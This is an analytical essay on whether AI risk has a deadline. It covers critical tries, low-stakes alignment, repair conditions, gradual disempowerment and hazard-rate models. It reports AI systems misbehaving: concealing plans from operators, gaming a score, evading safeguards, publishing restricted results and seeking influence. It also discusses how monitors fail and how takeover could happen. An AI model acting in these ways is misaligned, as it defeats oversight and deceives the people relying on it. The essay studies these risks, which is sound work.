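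In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms replies that the AIs in the book's scenario can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. He says Yudkowsky and Soares chose this deliberately to show that their core argument works without an intelligence explosion. He compares the situation to an asteroid noticed so late that engineers have only one attempt to deflect it, even though everything they know about spacecraft is relevant. Harms thinks work on weaker AI is useful but insufficient, because it lets people learn from failures on related and probably easier problems but doesn't give them a second attempt at the hard one.

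A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* distinguishes a time limit from a critical try, which is one that itself tends to prevent further tries. An asteroid heading for the earth mostly imposes a time limit, because a team that started early enough could launch a mission, see it fail and launch another. A shield close to the earth would be a critical try, since nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid hit it. Extra time helps in both cases, but it would not allow a second attempt with the shield.

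Harms is right that smooth progress doesn't prevent there being a first system that could do irrecoverable harm, just as a truck loaded one brick at a time still reaches the weight that breaks the bridge. But Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that the first critical try will almost certainly fail, and Collier's objection to this is much stronger. They have to show that what people learn from the last systems whose failures are survivable will be of too little use on the first system whose failure isn't. A large jump in capability between the two would explain why, but without one they need another reason.

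In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that incentives can change abruptly even when capability doesn't. A misaligned AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to wait, but a small improvement in concealment that let it hide all of them would give it good reason to act. A somewhat weaker system that could recognize what its operators would object to might avoid doing those things, and the operators would mistake it for a good AI.

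Barak thinks the book tacitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. He expects a long series of models, each with a little more responsibility than the last, and doubts that misalignment could stay hidden through all of them. For that to happen, one model would have to acquire covert goals, care about nothing except taking over, identify with its successors and wait several generations for one of them to act. The models in between would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He instead expects increasingly large failures, so that if the outcome is bad, people will have had "many shots and missed them all".

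Others in the discussion asked what would happen if the misaligned models were on the same side and so didn't mind waiting for a later one to take over. A commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* raised a similar, more serious problem with Barnett's suggestion of using existing AI systems to monitor slightly stronger new ones. If the usual training methods produce misaligned systems that behave well while they are weak, most of the monitors will eventually be misaligned too. On the other hand, a misaligned system that expects its developers to replace it might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, and people would probably notice if it failed.

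Deceptive behavior has mostly been clumsy so far, which supports Barak's view. Claude Fable 5, for example, admitted in its own notes that it was fishing for a better score. But nobody thinks such a model could take over the world, so its behavior isn't conclusive evidence of what a stronger one would do. The argument that there is a first critical try doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, but the argument that this try will almost certainly fail assumes either such a jump or that models become skilled at concealment before people have learned enough from clumsy attempts.

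### Alignment when mistakes are cheap

Premise 3 would hold almost by definition in a setting Christiano describes in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little and only the system's average behavior over a long period is important. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

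He makes this precise with three quantities. Let *T* be the number of decisions the system makes, *ρ* the most that a single decision can cost, and *k* the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within a bound of this form:

Total loss ≤ constant × *ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Suppose a system handles refund requests, its worst mistake costs $100, and it makes ten decisions before developers can retrain it on the results. It can lose at most $1,000 before a correction. If the constant is 1, the bound on total losses is $1 million for a million decisions, or $1 each, and $10 million for a hundred million decisions, or 10 cents each. The total keeps growing, but the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero.

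The bound becomes useless if one decision can lose everything at stake, because *ρ* is then as large as that total loss. It also gets worse as AI gets faster, even if each mistake still does little harm. If a company retrains its system once a week, the delay in calendar time is the same whether the system makes ten decisions a week or ten million, but *k* is a million times larger in the second case.

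The argument also assumes that a bound like this holds for neural networks. Mathematicians can prove one for simple, bowl-shaped training problems. Neural network training does not have that shape, although Christiano thinks something similar should hold in practice. The argument further assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, because retraining a system on mistaken judgments would teach it to repeat the mistakes. Christiano warns that if humans can't understand what AI is doing, things could still go badly wrong through thousands of changes too small to alarm anyone.

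### Four conditions for repair

The low-stakes setting takes for granted that harm is small and correction quick. Outside it, premise 3 needs more support. Developers can't repair a failure that they haven't noticed. The repair has to help with the next system as well as the present one, and somebody has to be left in a position to make it. It also has to be ready before a system that could do something worse is in use. This gives four conditions:

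1. Failures show early, while they still do little harm.
2. Early failures resemble later ones closely enough that fixing them helps with both.
3. The harm is reversible.
4. People correct failures faster than capability grows.

Repair can undermine the first condition. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model against its monitor, the model may learn to hide its bad behavior instead of stopping it. Recorded failures would fall in either case, so a developer who tracked only their number could not tell which had happened.

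Both sides of the debate accept that people can learn something from early failures. They disagree about whether people can learn enough, as several readers of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* pointed out. One participant in the discussion of Barak's essay observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment doesn't always ruin an old design. That is true of a toaster, but engineers know which differences between the two countries affect a toaster, such as the sockets, and nobody has a comparable list of differences between weak and strong AI systems.

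A first critical try would break the third condition. If there is such a try, the other three conditions have to take effect before it, and repair becomes a way of meeting the deadline. Repair would remove the deadline only if the harm stayed reversible at every level of capability that AI reached. Even DeepMind, which relies on continuity, says that developers can't wait for severe harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them. Barnett concludes in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* that if takeoff is likely to be continuous, researchers should concentrate on the problems that people can't solve as they come up.

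The fourth condition is that people can notice a failure, fix it and install the fix everywhere it is needed before a system capable of a worse failure comes into use. Suppose noticing takes two months, fixing three and installing one. This six-month repair is quick enough if the more dangerous system is a year away. The philosopher Will MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, guesses that AI would make three to five years of progress in one year once it had fully automated AI research. A step that used to take a year would then take about two and a half to four months, and the six-month repair would come too late. To keep up, safety researchers would have to speed up every stage of the repair.

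Noticing failures may be hard to speed up. One reader of *Irretrievability* gives the example of Mars Observer, an American space probe in which vapor built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting it. Noticing a failure also doesn't guarantee that it gets repaired. Another reader recounts that at least two people had worked out on paper how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so operators got instructions in their manuals to avoid the dangerous conditions. But the control system didn't display the figure operators needed to tell how close they were to those conditions. If this account is right, people knew about the problem in advance but fixed it only after the explosion.

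### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

The clearest recent example of repair comes from one company, OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described problems with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. A few staff had been using it under monitoring, and it took actions that nobody had authorized and that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something its operators would not have approved.

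OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training this model to remember them better improved its behavior. It added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task and can halt the work until the user has examined it, and it made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions. OpenAI then reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

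Iterative deployment worked here much as its supporters say it should. The first condition held, since the failures appeared in limited use, before any customer had the model. But they were easy to recognize once somebody looked, partly because in at least one case the model had openly stated that it was getting around a safeguard. The episode is therefore good evidence that developers can catch a system that is open about what it is doing, but much weaker evidence about a system that conceals its aims.

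The evidence on resemblance is mixed. OpenAI found that when the model did better on tests based on real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. But the old tests had failed because they didn't cover the new model's persistence, which set it apart from earlier models. Each stronger model may differ in some further way. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, which is a good reason to monitor models in use but doesn't suggest that the next surprise will be mild.

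The harm was small and almost all of it was reversible. In one case the model published a research result that OpenAI had told it to share only inside the company. OpenAI withdrew the result quickly, but outsiders had already seen it and used it in their own work. This hurt nobody, because the result was a better way to train a small language model. If the information had been dangerous, withdrawing it just as quickly would not have stopped outsiders from using it.

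OpenAI met the fourth condition by pausing. A pause gives the people making the repair as much time as they need with that model, but only if the company is willing to go without it and no rival uses the time to deploy something similar with weaker safeguards. A pause also doesn't slow the next model. OpenAI warned about Astra's skill at cyberattacks in August, when the rebuilt safeguards had been in use for a few months at most.

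## Slow loss of human control and the point of no return

OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model in July 2026 because hardly anyone depended on it. If the model had instead been scheduling the work of a country's hospitals for ten years, and the people who used to do that job had retired, switching it off for a few weeks would itself have been a disaster.

Premise 4 of the reply is that no step along the way is irreversible. Some people who reject this premise accept that AI will spread gradually, but they think humans could lose control through that gradual spread, because each step would make the next one easier to take and harder to undo.

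### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. On the usual "decisive" view, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources people need to live. On the "accumulative" view, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society until it collapses permanently from a shock it would once have survived. Greenhouse gases do damage in a similar way, through the buildup of many small emissions.

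Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak openly, and criminals can hack household devices, even refrigerators. People live with all this until attackers use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't calm people who no longer believe anything they hear, and each is too busy with its own crisis to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

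The blackout leads to collapse only because of the damage AI had done in the years before it, and no single day in those years stands out as the moment when everything was lost. One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can quickly spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

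### Why institutions serve people

In that scenario, people can tell that something is wrong long before the catastrophe. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that might happen without any crisis. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because institutions have always needed people to do their work and thinking, a need that AI could end.

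Firms need workers, so most adults can earn a wage, and firms make what those adults want to buy. Workers can also refuse a task or go on strike. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, people's wages shrink and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People would also gradually drop out of business decisions, because a manager who insisted on understanding each one would be too slow.

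Culture has so far depended mainly on people to create and spread it, so an idea that ruins the lives of everyone who adopts it tends not to last. AI can produce far more material than people can and tailor it to each person's weaknesses. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or because other AI systems repeat them, even if those ideas are bad for the people who hear them.

A state that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. It also needs officials and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Oil-rich states give some idea of this, since a government that can sell oil needs less from its people. A government with automated police would also have less to fear from its citizens.

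Today, people can often use one kind of influence to make up for losing another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on their former employers, and citizens with a bad government can strike. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all these remedies at the same time. People without wages have less money for campaigns and newspapers. A state with powerful AI can shape what they read and make it harder for them to organize. If people come to see human judgment as slow and old-fashioned, new laws will hand more decisions to AI, and firms will then need even fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence would be global and permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction. They add that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

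*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how this might begin. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI that works alone. Suppose a newspaper columnist lets an assistant choose the opinions as well as the words, and so produces five columns a day. Colleagues who still think for themselves can't keep up, and the newspaper gradually fills with opinions that nobody on the staff holds. The study distinguishes this from ordinary deference, such as following a good doctor's advice, in which the patient loses nothing. People do lose something when an assistant distorts their picture of the world or their own values. The columnist can still stop using the assistant, though at some disadvantage, so this is at most an early stage of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

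Ownership is a serious problem for their argument. Someone who owns shares doesn't need a wage, and a company that replaces its staff with AI may make its shareholders richer. If everyone owned shares, or if the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people could keep their spending power and much of their influence over what firms make. But owners rely on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may not be able to. People who lived entirely on shares or state payments would therefore depend more on the state, at a time when the state no longer depended on them.

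People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But British kings resisted losing their power, and Charles I was executed after losing a civil war. If today's owners are like him, they will notice that they are losing control and fight to keep it. If a few of them succeed, most people will have lost their influence to other people. That would be terrible for those who lost it, but it would not be a loss of human control to AI.

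### Reliance that grows until failure is fatal

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which AI spreads widely and for a while seems to be working. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Trial and error works well when results are quick and measurable, so machine learning will be much better at reducing the number of reports than at making people safe. At first the police may reduce reports by catching burglars. Later they may find it easier to hide their failures and make it hard to complain.

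For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But the system eventually becomes too complicated to correct without AI, and the AI that helps them also pursues something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether things are going badly, because people will be getting richer and the loss of control will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He writes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" what has happened.

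This first part of the story could last a long time, but it might end suddenly in the second part. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, since behaving well is a good way to get more influence, and it would stay useful for as long as people could replace it. Meanwhile, people would rely on AI more and more, until they could not recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together.

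Christiano thinks the failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the strain, which puts others in conditions they have never met, and those fail too. The influence-seeking systems then have no reason to behave, because they gain more from the chaos than from being useful. Ordinary accidents can be just as destructive, but here the survivors would have to live with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. The failure might also happen without any visible destruction, for example if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

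Correlated failures make this scenario dangerous. Suppose a hospital has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. If the same conditions defeat all of them, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about alignment. Developers increasingly combine several alignment techniques because none is certain to work, but the combination is much safer only if the techniques don't all fail in the same situations.

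Christiano's story also raises a problem for premise 3, that people notice failures and repair them before worse ones come. Mitigation may be expensive, so governments may do little until they see a clear warning. But if engineers are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to provide that warning. An organization could have an excellent record of repairing failures until one destroys it.

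### How a slow cause can have a sudden effect

These accounts assume that slow pressure can produce a sudden and lasting change. A standard equation shows how that is possible:

dx/dt = *r* + *x* − *x*³

Let *x* stand for how far AI has taken over the decisions that matter. People are mostly in control when *x* is negative, and AI mostly is when *x* is positive. Let *r* stand for the outside pressure to hand decisions over, for example because AI is cheaper or because rivals already use it. The equation gives how fast *x* changes. The term *x* makes either situation self-reinforcing, because people in control use that control to keep it, while institutions that depend on AI come to depend on it more. The term −*x*³ stops *x* from growing without limit.

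For any fixed *r*, *x* comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero, which means where *r* = *x*³ − *x*. If *r* is 0, *x* can rest at −1 or at 1. It can also balance at 0, but only as a pencil balances on its point. Suppose society starts near −1 and *r* rises slowly, then slowly falls again:

| Pressure *r* | *x* while *r* is rising | *x* while *r* is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
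| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As *r* rises from 0 to 0.38, *x* rises gradually from −1.00 to −0.63. Between 0.38 and 0.39, the lower resting point disappears and *x* moves to 1.16. The threshold is at the peak of the curve *x*³ − *x* where *x* is negative. The slope, 3*x*² − 1, is zero there, so *x* is −1/√3 and *r* is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385.

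Undoing the last small increase in *r* does not bring *x* back. Even at *r* = 0, with no outside pressure, *x* stays at 1.00. To get back to the lower state, people have to push *r* below about −0.385. In the hospital example, even if AI stopped being cheaper than human schedulers, the hospital would still have to train new schedulers to go back, at considerable cost, while it depended on the AI.

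A shock can also tip the system before *r* reaches the threshold. To do so, it has to push *x* past the balancing point, which takes an increase of more than 1.00 at *r* = 0, a little over 0.45 at *r* = 0.30, and a little over 0.11 at *r* = 0.38. This is how the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario could destroy a society that would have survived the same blackout twenty years earlier.

The model is an illustration, not evidence about any real society. Nobody knows how to measure *r* or *x*, or whether anything like this equation connects them. Kasirzadeh says that catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such jumps, fits the argument well, but does not apply it in detail.

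The jump also depends on the assumption that handing over decisions reinforces itself. If people resisted more strongly as they lost more control, a better equation might be dx/dt = *r* − *x* − *x*³, which has only one resting point for each value of *r*. At *r* = 0.39, *x* would then be only about 0.35, and it would return to 0 if the pressure stopped. Whether gradual disempowerment has a point of no return therefore depends largely on whether the habit of relying on AI is stronger than people's resistance to it.

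### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo gives examples of how the point of no return could come before any AI takeover. In one, AI is good at persuasion but weak at everything else, and people use it to make politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the danger seriously.

Christiano describes another way this could happen in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI systems, which he compares to employees. Together these systems are much more powerful than humanity. At some point people can no longer reverse the arrangement, because they have no other way to get the work done and the systems could stop them. By then, AI systems that don't want to go back are doing almost everything in the world.

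The date of a point of no return depends on how well and how quickly people can respond, as well as on AI. A forest fire is out of control much sooner for a crew with shovels than for a crew with aircraft. In the threshold model, with *r* at 0.39, just past the threshold of 0.385, *x* rises at a speed of only about 0.005 when it is near −0.58, but about 150 times as fast when it reaches 0.5. People who could quickly cut *r* to 0.30 would still be in time if *x* had not yet passed about −0.34, but those who needed years to agree on a law might be too late even before *r* reached the threshold.

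A government could postpone the point of no return without improving any AI system. It could keep trained staff in hospitals and control rooms, or pass a law in advance that let it withdraw an AI system quickly. If every hospital lets its last schedulers retire, the point of no return comes sooner, even if the AI stays the same.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, society slides toward disaster with little resistance. In the past, people who lost out to new machines fought back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Campaigners have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, and the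 Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI during its 2023 dispute with the film and television studios.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results in each. People may also react to what they expect AI to become, so a prediction of disempowerment could help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions are strong enough to redirect AI development, which may happen before very powerful AI exists.

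The history of nuclear power supports this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the dangers of nuclear power were felt locally and provoked a powerful backlash, which most people think severely limited its growth in many countries. But people know when a reactor has melted down. In Christiano's story, they are getting richer and can't agree on whether anything is wrong, so their resistance is likely to be weaker and less well directed.

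The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes small recoveries. Jedlička also concedes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters mostly had only a short-lived effect, and that a government that crushes a revolt may end up more secure than before. Jedlička further concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any uprising, and that humanity could still lose control permanently. The history of protest is therefore a good reason to expect conflict, but it doesn't give much reason to think people will win.

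Striking writers hurt a studio because it can't make its shows without them. If AI could write the shows, the same strike would do the studio little harm. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about institutions in general, and it implies that resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička's objection therefore changes the deadline more than it removes it, because people would have to push back before they lost the means to do so.

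In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, slow damage to society matters far more than a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Their examples include growing inequality, the decline of the free press, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy. They compare this shift in focus to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on attackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also consider such risks "unlikely to be existential", though still extremely serious.

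The Industrial Revolution is one precedent. It brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and people responded with new political movements. Many countries eventually made factories safer and gave workers the vote. That is encouraging, but factory owners needed workers the whole time, and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers, so it provides little evidence about whether people could win such reforms from institutions that did not need them.

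Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count gradual disempowerment as existential only if people have permanently lost their influence, with no realistic way to restore it. However much work people delegate to AI, they have not reached that point if they can still replace the systems or change the rules. This demanding test favors Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody has shown that the loss would be permanent. But premise 4 also requires a strong claim, that people could always take their influence back, and nobody has shown that either.

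Handing decisions to AI doesn't always reduce people's control over their lives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. An airline passenger, for example, has no control over the engines but still decides where to go. Counting the decisions that AI makes would therefore be a bad way to measure disempowerment. A better measure would be whether people could switch to a different AI system and whether anyone could shut the current one down.

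### A deadline that nobody can see

If a point of no return exists, people may recognize it only after passing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Without any change in the rules or the chain of command, an officer might go from approving every strike the system recommends because the recommendations are good to approving every one because no one on the staff remembers how to choose a target without the system.

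There may still be warning signs, because systems near a threshold often take longer to recover from small disturbances. In the threshold model, *x* returns to its resting point about ten times more slowly at *r* = 0.38 than at *r* = 0. A health ministry could look for a similar slowdown by switching off its scheduling software for a day every year and recording how long hospitals took to get back to normal. If recovery took two hours one year and two days a few years later, the hospitals would be losing the ability to manage without the software.

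Such a test would show the direction of change better than the distance left, since two days might be close to the limit or nowhere near it. Kasirzadeh lists the search for early warning signals as an open question, and proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A regulator that looked only at hospitals could miss that the power company and the telephone network relied on the same model.

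Gradual spread therefore does not establish premise 4, because a series of small steps may be impossible to undo even if most of them were reversible when people took them. The evidence doesn't show that such a series is under way or that it would end in catastrophe. But it also doesn't rule out a deadline that no forecaster has put a date on and that people could miss without knowing it.

### Whether technical alignment would be enough

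Technical alignment would help most in Christiano's story, which describes what he expects if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Aligned systems would not seek influence for themselves, and they would tell the police chief that complaints were falling only because people found it too hard to complain. Alignment would help less in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where attackers cause some of the worst damage with AI that does exactly what they ask.

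Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep humans in control. A reasonable reply is that people with aligned AI could ask it where things were heading. If it told them they were about to lose all their influence, they would ask how to prevent that, and it would help them find allies and draft an agreement. On this view, if people lose their influence without realizing it, their AI can't have been well aligned.

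That reply works best if the AI answers to individual people, but much of the most powerful AI will answer to companies and government departments. An AI that faithfully serves a company's growth target may recommend replacing the last human managers while remaining perfectly aligned with the company. Good advice also can't remove competitive pressure. Each firm might know that everyone would be better off if all firms kept people in charge, and still hand over its decisions because it expects its rivals to. Aligned AI could help firms negotiate an agreement, but they would have to want one and trust each other to keep it.

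*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay from about October 2025, assumes that takeoff is smooth, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, that defenses against runaway AI work and that superintelligent systems may be fairly kind. It still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, so the ones most eager to grab resources would eventually outnumber the rest. Even a kind first generation would have to build lasting safeguards before its successors stopped caring about humans, and many generations of AI might pass in a single year. The essay acknowledges great uncertainty and calls its optimistic assumptions very unrealistic. If it is right, even a smooth takeoff has an early deadline, and the alignment needed by then requires much more than obedience and is harder than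 anything laboratories are now attempting.

Success at ordinary alignment could even bring the loss of control closer. Hospitals and banks hand over decisions slowly partly because they don't trust AI. Reliable AI would remove that reason for caution, which would raise *r* in the threshold model. A hospital is most likely to let its last human scheduler retire without a replacement if its scheduling system never makes a serious mistake.

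## What a smoothly rising risk does to the cost of delay

Suppose the danger from AI grows as more people and institutions use it, with no sudden jump or hidden threshold. Even if the critic is right to infer that no single date decides whether alignment comes in time, it doesn't follow that alignment can wait. No particular cigarette decides whether a smoker gets lung cancer, but it matters a great deal whether they quit at 30 or at 60.

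### Adding up a hazard

The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of a catastrophe by time *T* is:

P(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve, or the cumulative hazard. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a monthly hazard of 0.01 that lasts twelve months. Over the year this adds up to 0.12, which makes a catastrophe about 11% likely. The chance is slightly below 12% because the hazard in June matters only if no catastrophe happened from January to May.

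A single deadline is the special case in which nearly all the risk falls within one short period. Alignment that is ready before that period reduces almost all of the risk, but afterwards there is little left to reduce. If the risk is spread over decades, late alignment still reduces the risk still to come.

### Forty years of gradual adoption

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Let adoption follow an S-shaped logistic curve that is half complete in year 15, with a width of 3 years:

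*a*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − 15)/3))

Adoption is then 16% complete in year 10 and 84% complete in year 20. In this 40-year example, the hazard is 2% a year multiplied by the fraction of adoption completed, and finishing alignment cuts the hazard by 90% from that day on.

If researchers finish in year 20, AI use up to then is equivalent to 5.5 years at full adoption, and use afterwards is equivalent to about 19.5 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 5.5 + 0.002 × 19.5, or about 0.149, which gives a 13.8% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the same calculation for other dates and for a steeper adoption curve with a width of 1 year. The last column assumes the whole hazard comes from one event in year 15.

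| Alignment finished in | Adoption curve 3 years wide | Adoption curve 1 year wide | One event in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Year 10 | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Year 15 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 4.9%, if just in time |
| Year 20 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 39.3% |
| Year 25 | 20.7% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| Year 30 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 39.3% |
| Never | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |

If the risk comes from a single event in year 15, alignment that arrives a day late raises the total risk by 34 percentage points, and further delay adds nothing. With gradual adoption, the critic is right that late work is still valuable, because even alignment that arrives ten years after the midpoint cuts the total risk almost in half, from 39.3% to 20.7%.

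Every year of delay adds risk. Finishing in year 10 instead of year 5 adds about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay. Each year of delay adds about 0.5 points between years 10 and 15, 1.1 between years 15 and 20, and nearly 1.4 between years 20 and 25. The yearly increase then levels off because adoption is almost complete.

A year's delay adds little risk if alignment is finished early, but the timing of the delay itself doesn't matter. Suppose alignment takes 20 years of research, so that researchers who start now will finish in year 20. If they waste a year, they will finish in year 21, and the risk will be 1.3 points higher, whether they waste year 1, when hardly anyone uses AI, or year 19. People who see little harm around them and decide to start later therefore add as much risk as they would by delaying near the end, though they won't notice for a long time.

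The steeper adoption curve does little to turn the gradual case into a deadline. It makes finishing in year 15 somewhat safer, since less AI is in use before then, and it makes the added risk from delay rise more abruptly afterwards. Finishing in year 20 or 25 is about as valuable as under the gentler curve. Even if the whole world adopted AI overnight in year 15, alignment in year 25 would still leave a risk of about 21%, because the hazard comes from using AI, which continues after year 15.

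### Risks that last and risks of passing through

The result would be very different if the danger came from the change itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular state and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk in *The Precipice*, comes from moving to a new state.

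AI brings both state risks and transition risks. A hospital that relies on a flawed AI system faces a state risk, since it is exposed every day it uses the system. Switching on a model that is stronger than any before it, and whose behavior nobody has seen, carries a transition risk.

To turn the worked example into a transition risk, let the hazard depend on how fast adoption is rising instead of how far it has got, and scale it so that the total risk without alignment is again 39%. The risks then look like this:

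| Alignment finished in | Transition 3 years wide | Transition 1 year wide |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 6% | 5% |
| Year 10 | 11% | 5% |
| Year 15 | 24% | 24% |
| Year 20 | 35% | 39% |
| Year 25 | 38% | 39% |

A steeper curve does produce a deadline. With the narrow transition, alignment prevents most of the risk if it arrives in year 10 but almost none if it arrives in year 20. With the wider one, the danger lasts a decade rather than a day, but late work still loses most of its value. So slow diffusion alone doesn't show that late alignment remains useful. The danger must also come mainly from living with AI, not from the period of getting used to it or from each new advance.

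Gan models the risk as a mixture of state hazard, which builds up with every month that an AI model is in use, and step hazard, which builds up with every gain in capability, however quickly it comes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that an unrestrained takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI.

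The hazard in this scenario rises smoothly, but three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. A smoothly rising risk can therefore still create something very close to a deadline.

Gan also calculates what it is worth to pause development for a month while safety research continues at its usual level. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes (approximately), and *w* the hazard of standing still for that month:

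Hazard saved by a month's pause ≈ *m* × *A* − *w*

At the start, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002, so the pause reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Just before month 16, pausing begins to add more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. An early pause helps more here because each month of research lowers the risk in all the months that follow. The calculation assumes that what researchers learn from weak models still works on strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, Gan finds that the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month 9.

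### Whether going faster can be safer

State risk is an argument for speed, since people crossing a dangerous stretch of road may be safer if they hurry. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that faster economic growth would raise the risk of catastrophe at first but improve humanity's chances of surviving in the long run. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument from simpler parts.

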